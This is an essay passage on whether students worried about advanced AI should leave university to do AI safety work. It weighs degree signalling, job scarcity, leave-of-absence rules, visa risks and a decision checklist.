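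Estimates of how much of the return to education comes from signalling give a better idea of what half a degree is worth. Suppose students gain skills at a steady rate over four years, the signal comes only with the diploma, and a student leaves after two years. If 77 percent of the return comes from skills and 23 percent from signalling, as Kaymak estimated, the student gets just under 40 percent of the return to the full degree. Kejriwal and colleagues attributed much more of the return to the diploma, and on their estimates the student gets only about 13 percent, excluding the part they attributed to ability bias.

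Completing half of a degree gives less than half the benefit of finishing it, and perhaps far less. This is an argument especially against leaving in the final year, when students have already put in most of the time and money and are a few months from gaining the degree's signal to employers.

These estimates are for workers in general. Many people leave university because of money, illness or bad marks, and their wages are a poor guide to what someone who leaves with a job offer will earn. The lost signal of a degree also matters less in jobs such as programming, where employers can see ability early.

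### How far the two worlds overlap

The two cultures share some people and places. The clearest link is Olah, a Thiel fellow who became a leading safety researcher and co-founded a frontier lab. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners of the Academy, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a listed speaker for both the Academy and a16z's alpha fellowship. The Academy is in San Francisco, across the bay from Constellation and its fellowships in Berkeley.

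These links are mainly through companies that build AI. They don't show that the start-up programmes pay for safety research or prepare people to do it. Biyani's announcement gives building Claude Code, a coding product, as an example of the work the programme's graduates might do at Anthropic.

### Founders and junior researchers

The comparison works best for research that needs only a laptop and a modest budget. Thiel found that software suited his fellows much better than science did, because one person with a computer could start with little money. Much AI safety work is similar. A student can build an evaluation or study a small open model, and a hiring manager can check the result without asking for a transcript. Funding can also come quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund began paying John Wentworth the same year he quit his job.

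The case for hurrying is also much the same. A City Journal profile of the fellowship's early organisers included the argument that a young person with a laptop can now move so fast that they lose far more by waiting four years than they once would have. Short AI timelines increase that loss.

Founders own part of what they build, unlike junior researchers. Suppose 20 students leave university to start companies. One makes $20 million and the rest make nothing, so the average is $1 million. Now suppose 20 students leave two years early to look for research jobs at $200,000 a year, and five succeed. Each earns $400,000 in the two years they would have spent studying, so the average across all 20 is $100,000. These numbers are invented, but a salary has no equivalent of the $20 million. Even the founders' average is a better deal for investors, who can back all 20 companies, than for any one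 student. Newsweek found that Thiel's funds had invested in several fellows' companies, though Thiel called these investments passive and minor.

Someone worried about AI may care more about the research than the pay, and one good idea in safety could be worth more than a hundred ordinary papers. Research can therefore have a large upside, like founding a company, but the benefits go to everyone else, while the student bears the consequences of failing. A funder that wants students to take this risk could reasonably offer to pay for their return to university if the research doesn't work out.

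A founder can also create their own job. A researcher can start an organisation, as Yudkowsky did, but most newcomers to AI safety need someone to hire or fund them, and there are few openings. MATS turned away about 94 percent of its applicants for summer 2026. A student whose start-up fails has at least run a company, which other start-ups may value, while one who spends a year unsuccessfully applying for fellowships has much less to show for it.

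Customers rarely ask whether a founder graduated, but CAISI requires a degree for its computer scientist posts and the EU AI Office asks its specialists for a diploma. The Academy's students will leave with neither. People without degrees can still get a hearing at prominent institutions. Olah, who has no degree, spoke about AI at the Vatican (Fortune, 2026), but he did so as a co-founder of Anthropic, a position that a 20-year-old leaving university cannot count on reaching.

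## Students who leave university because they expect advanced AI soon

A few students have left university to work on AI safety without a company of their own or a grant like Olah's. They expect AI to overtake people within a few years and think a degree is a poor use of the time left. Most public information about them comes from one Forbes article from August 2025.

### Two students who left

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left the next year. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", she told Forbes. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, a Futurism article about the interview, she thought the way companies are pursuing AGI leads to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She had gone to MIT hoping to meet people who wanted to make AI safe, but was apparently disappointed. By August 2025 she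 was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back.

Adam Kaufman left Harvard, where he studied physics and computer science, to work full-time at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI systems, according to *No Fate But What We Make*, a summary of the Forbes article on the personal blog elmerdata.ai. Redwood was a likely employer for someone leaving university early, because it had the lowest share of researchers who had started a PhD among three non-profits whose staff a commenter once counted.

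They held those jobs in August 2025, and either may have moved since. Both had also won places at universities that reject nearly all applicants. An employer can count that admission in their favour even without the degree, as with the students who leave Yale for the Thiel Fellowship.

### Counting the "exodus"

elmerdata.ai wrote of a "rare dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT, and Hooper, an opinion blogger at the Times of Israel, of an "exodus". The named cases come to two.

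Other students have surely done the same without talking to a reporter. Suppose twenty students a year left Harvard and MIT because they were worried about AI. About one Harvard student in twenty takes a leave of absence each year, according to a 2017 figure that Rodriguez cites in a student paper. That is about 350 of Harvard's roughly 7,000 undergraduates. At MIT, about 150 students a year apply for readmission (MIT, 2016). The twenty would be around 4 percent of the combined 500, too few to notice in the totals.

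Both figures are about ten years old, so they can't show whether more students have left since ChatGPT appeared. Nobody seems to have published a count of students' reasons for leaving. MIT's online leave form asked students what they planned to do, but the question was optional, according to *How to leave MIT (and come back)* (2016) in the student newspaper, The Tech.

### The Harvard survey

Writers on the subject also cite *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues invited every Harvard undergraduate to take part in April 2024. They got 326 responses and kept 273, about 4 percent of the student body, after a reading-comprehension check.

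Around 40 percent of those students, or about 110 people, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording came from a 2023 public statement by the Center for AI Safety. The website elmerdata.ai reported the figure as "half of Harvard undergraduates".

Even 40 percent is probably a little high for Harvard as a whole. Computer science students were overrepresented among respondents, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement. Hirabayashi and colleagues doubted that the skew mattered much. They could compare respondents with other students by subject, sex and year, but not by existing worry about AI, and worried students may have been more likely to respond. Two of the four authors belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team.

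None of the main findings concerns leaving university, but some suggest that few students were considering it. About 40 percent expected AI to be more capable than people in almost all regards within 30 years. Students who expect this in the 2050s have time to finish a degree. More than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on the future impact of AI, which students planning to leave would be unlikely to request.

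### Fear of catastrophe and fear of automation

Nikola Jurković, who co-wrote the survey and was a Harvard alumnus by 2025, gave Forbes a different reason from Blair's for leaving university. He argued that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

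The survey suggests that his worry is much more common than hers. Students could describe their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, and Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted the answers into 134 entries, of which 44 were about job loss and nine about extinction. Around 45 percent of all respondents feared that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was roughly the same among future bankers, researchers and public health workers. If students ever leave in large numbers, it will probably be because they are worried about their careers.

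Jurković's argument is about money and working years, so one can calculate when it holds. A student with *n* years of study left who expects paid human work to end in *T* years can expect *T* years of pay by leaving, or *T* − *n* years at a higher rate by finishing. Finishing earns more in total if graduate pay is more than *T*/(*T* − *n*) times what the student could earn now. Tuition would raise this threshold.

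| Paid work ends in | 1 year of study left | 2 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 years | 1.11 times | 1.25 times | 1.43 times |
| 20 years | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.18 times |

American graduates earn about twice as much as other workers, and perhaps 1.5 times as much after correcting for ability bias. A student who would take an ordinary job therefore does better to finish in nearly every cell of the table. The exceptions are in the top row, where a student with two years left roughly breaks even and one with three years left does better to leave. If a student already has an offer from a lab that would pay the same with or without the diploma, finishing loses money even on a 20-year forecast.

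A student who expects human extinction before they graduate has no reason to care about graduate pay, and little reason to care about a salary now. Blair's fear explains why a degree looked pointless to her, but it doesn't by itself explain why she chose the Center for AI Safety when she could have gone travelling. Her choice makes sense if she thought the work could lower the risk. The relevant comparison is then between how much she could add now and how much she could add after two more years at MIT, as in the earlier break-even example for a PhD.

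The two fears can also lead people to choose different employers. Someone worried about a short career might reasonably join a frontier lab or an AI start-up, where the pay is best, but someone with Blair's view of the risk would see those companies as causing the problem.

Both kinds of student need a forecast of the right event. In one forum discussion, a commenter complained that people treat a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus as a prediction of when AI will do everything humans do. The question was only about when a single system would pass four hard tests, and a system could pass them without being able to replace a middle manager or a plumber. Unlike many others, Jurković avoided this mistake by giving separate dates for AGI and for the automation of the economy.

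Sceptics told both groups not to be so alarmed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, said in August 2025 that AGI was extremely unlikely to arrive within five years, and Landymore reported signs that progress was stalling. Their doubts about the pace of progress now look weaker, since progress in 2026 outran most forecasts. The students may still be wrong about extinction, because fast progress alone doesn't imply it.

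### Brown's advice and the case for finishing

In November 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the o1 reasoning model, appeared on Sequoia Capital's AI podcast *Training Data*. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, he thought that a promising student would do best to leave university and join one of the AI labs now, and called this his most controversial opinion. He was talking about AI labs in general, not safety work.

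One of Brown's reasons was that he expects fast progress to continue for the next two years, partly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other was that he had hired people who left before their final year of undergraduate study, and they had performed exceptionally well. When the interviewer pointed out that he had completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon himself, Brown replied that he had studied before the current boom.

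Brown's hires are evidence that a lab can do well by taking students early, but they are poor evidence of how students fare when they leave, because his sample leaves out those who left and never got an interview. He also gains from the advice if it works, as Nanda did when Engels left a PhD. And a student can't simply decide to join a lab. Brown conceded that shortages of computing power and the continued need for human experts could slow AI's self-improvement, and either would give students more time.

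A student who was thinking of dropping out felt worse at coding than ChatGPT and feared that too many computer science graduates would soon be competing for too few junior jobs. A person who replied on a forum had some sympathy, because they were finishing a PhD that they suspected AI would soon be able to do. They still strongly discouraged almost anyone who wanted a high-impact career from dropping out. They thought people in effective altruism underrate what students learn at university, and they suspected that a degree would become a stronger signal as AI made work tests less informative.

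They made one exception, for a student with "an excellent outside option". An offer from OpenAI would surely qualify, so the two pieces of advice agree about the students Brown hired but conflict over those who would have to leave before looking for a job. For the second group, the forum reply is more convincing because openings for newcomers are so scarce. Students can also apply to labs and fellowships while still enrolled, though this would take some evenings.

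Patrick Collison left MIT twice before building the payments company Stripe. Fore (2026), in *Despite dropping out of MIT to build $159 billion fintech Stripe*, reports that Collison doesn't think dropping out is the key to seizing the opportunity in AI. His return to MIT after first leaving is also a small example of why it helps to keep that option open.

Leaving university can also harm other people. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) argues that when labs draw students and professors away from universities, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. One student's departure makes no difference to that risk, but the argument is somewhat relevant to a student who wants to work in governance, where at least one employer, the EU AI Office, asks for a diploma.

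### Leave of absence

A student who wants to try AI safety work rarely has to drop out. Most American universities offer a leave of absence, which lets students pause their studies and return later. The terms vary widely between universities.

Harvard's leave rules are among the loosest. They set no limit on how long a leave lasts or how many a student takes, according to Harvard's *Considering a leave of absence*. Most students take one or two terms. Harvard switches off a student's email account after three years away and asks for proof of financial stability after five. A student in good standing can ordinarily return for any term by giving eight weeks' notice, according to *Leaves of Absence*, from Harvard's Adams House, while one on probation has to petition a board and show that they are ready. "Dropout" in a news story can therefore be misleading, because someone who left Harvard three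 years ago may still only have to write to a dean to return.

Until 2016, students who left MIT had to apply for readmission. Only 65 to 75 percent succeeded at the first attempt, though most of the others got in later. That year MIT proposed replacing the terms "withdrawal" and "readmission" with "leave" and "return". It also created a leave that students could take once, for up to two years, with a guaranteed place at the end. A reporter from The Tech filled in the form in one minute and 14 seconds. After the new procedures came in, 98 percent of applications to return succeeded, up from about 70 percent, according to The Tech.

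Students on leave from MIT still have to apply to return. MIT won't consider anyone who has since earned a bachelor's degree elsewhere or is enrolled at another institution, according to its *What you need to know*. It also asks returning students for a letter from their adviser explaining how they will complete the degree, as described in MIT's *Supporting a Student on Leave*. Students should check the current limit on the length of leave with MIT before relying on the two years and the guarantee from 2016.

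Yale is stricter about how long students can be away. Its *Time Away and Return* allows four terms of leave in total, not counting medical leave, and Yale withdraws students who don't come back after the fourth.

MIT students who take leave have 72 hours to move out of university housing and no guarantee of a room when they return, according to MIT's *Leave of Absences for Undergraduates*. Harvard students on leave lose access to dormitories, dining halls, the library and the university's health service, although those on its insurance plan can ask for six more months of cover. Anyone who leaves Harvard in the middle of a term gets no grades for it and may still owe part of the fees. Students with loans usually have to start repaying them six months after they stop being enrolled, as Yale warns its students. Both the extra insurance and the delay before loan repayments would run out during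 a full year away.

### Foreign students

For foreign students in the United States, a leave of absence can be nearly as drastic as dropping out. A student on leave may lose valid visa status and would then have to leave the country, according to MIT's *Withdrawals or Leaves of Absence*. MIT and Harvard both tell students on visas to talk to their international offices before deciding.

An American student can take a year off from MIT and spend it at Redwood in Berkeley. A student from India who does the same may have to fly home, and would then need a work visa to come back for the job. The H-1B visa is hard to get with an unfinished degree. Foreign students who graduate have also long been able to work in the US for a year or more on their student status, and someone who leaves early may lose that chance. Safer options are a fellowship in a country where the student already has the right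 to work, or a summer fellowship that requires no leave.

### Why a reversible year is different

Invented numbers can illustrate the value of being able to return to university. Suppose a student values a safety job that works out at 10, graduating on time at 6, graduating a year late at 5, and having neither a job nor a degree at 2.

- With a leave of absence, the student gets 10 if the job works out and 5 if it doesn't. That beats staying if the chance of success is above 20 percent.
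- By dropping out for good, the student gets 10 or 2. That beats staying only if the chance of success is above 50 percent.

A student who thinks the odds are one in three should take the leave and shouldn't drop out.

Short timelines might be a reason to stop studying, but even a student who expects AGI in three years does better to take leave than to drop out. If AGI does arrive by then, the student on leave will have done the same work as one who dropped out, and will have lost nothing by keeping their place. If it doesn't, only the student on leave can easily finish the degree.

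However, an employer may hesitate to train someone who might return to university in September. A student can address this by agreeing a fixed period with the employer. Fellowships also fit the academic calendar well, since one term away plus a summer is long enough for any of the main programmes, and some accept current undergraduates. By the end of a fellowship, the student also has a mentor who can say whether they should carry on.

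Returning may be harder than the rules suggest. After a year of earning a salary, a student may find that their friends have graduated and that seminars feel slow. Most Thiel fellows never went back, and some may have stayed away without ever deciding to. A student who sets a date for deciding whether to return, as the former doctoral student in Germany did, is less likely to do that.

### A checklist

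Two students who both expect AGI by 2029 can sensibly make opposite choices about leaving university. A student with two years of study left can reasonably leave if they have a signed offer from a lab in their country of citizenship and enough money for a bad year. A student who has one term left, is on a student visa and plans to start applying for jobs after leaving should finish the degree.

| Fact | Favours taking a leave | Favours staying enrolled |
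|---|---|---|
| Job in hand | A written offer from an employer or fellowship | A plan to apply after leaving |
| Study remaining | Two years or more | A year or less |
| Savings | Several months' living costs, or pay that starts at once | No savings, and loans due after six months |
| Right to work | Citizenship or residence where the job is | A student visa that depends on enrolment |
| Way back | Good standing and written terms of return | Probation, or no leave left to use |
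| Work to show | A project that someone in the field would vouch for | Strong views about AI and nothing built yet |
| Later plans | Engineering or research at a lab or non-profit | A professorship, the EU AI Office or a CAISI computer scientist post |
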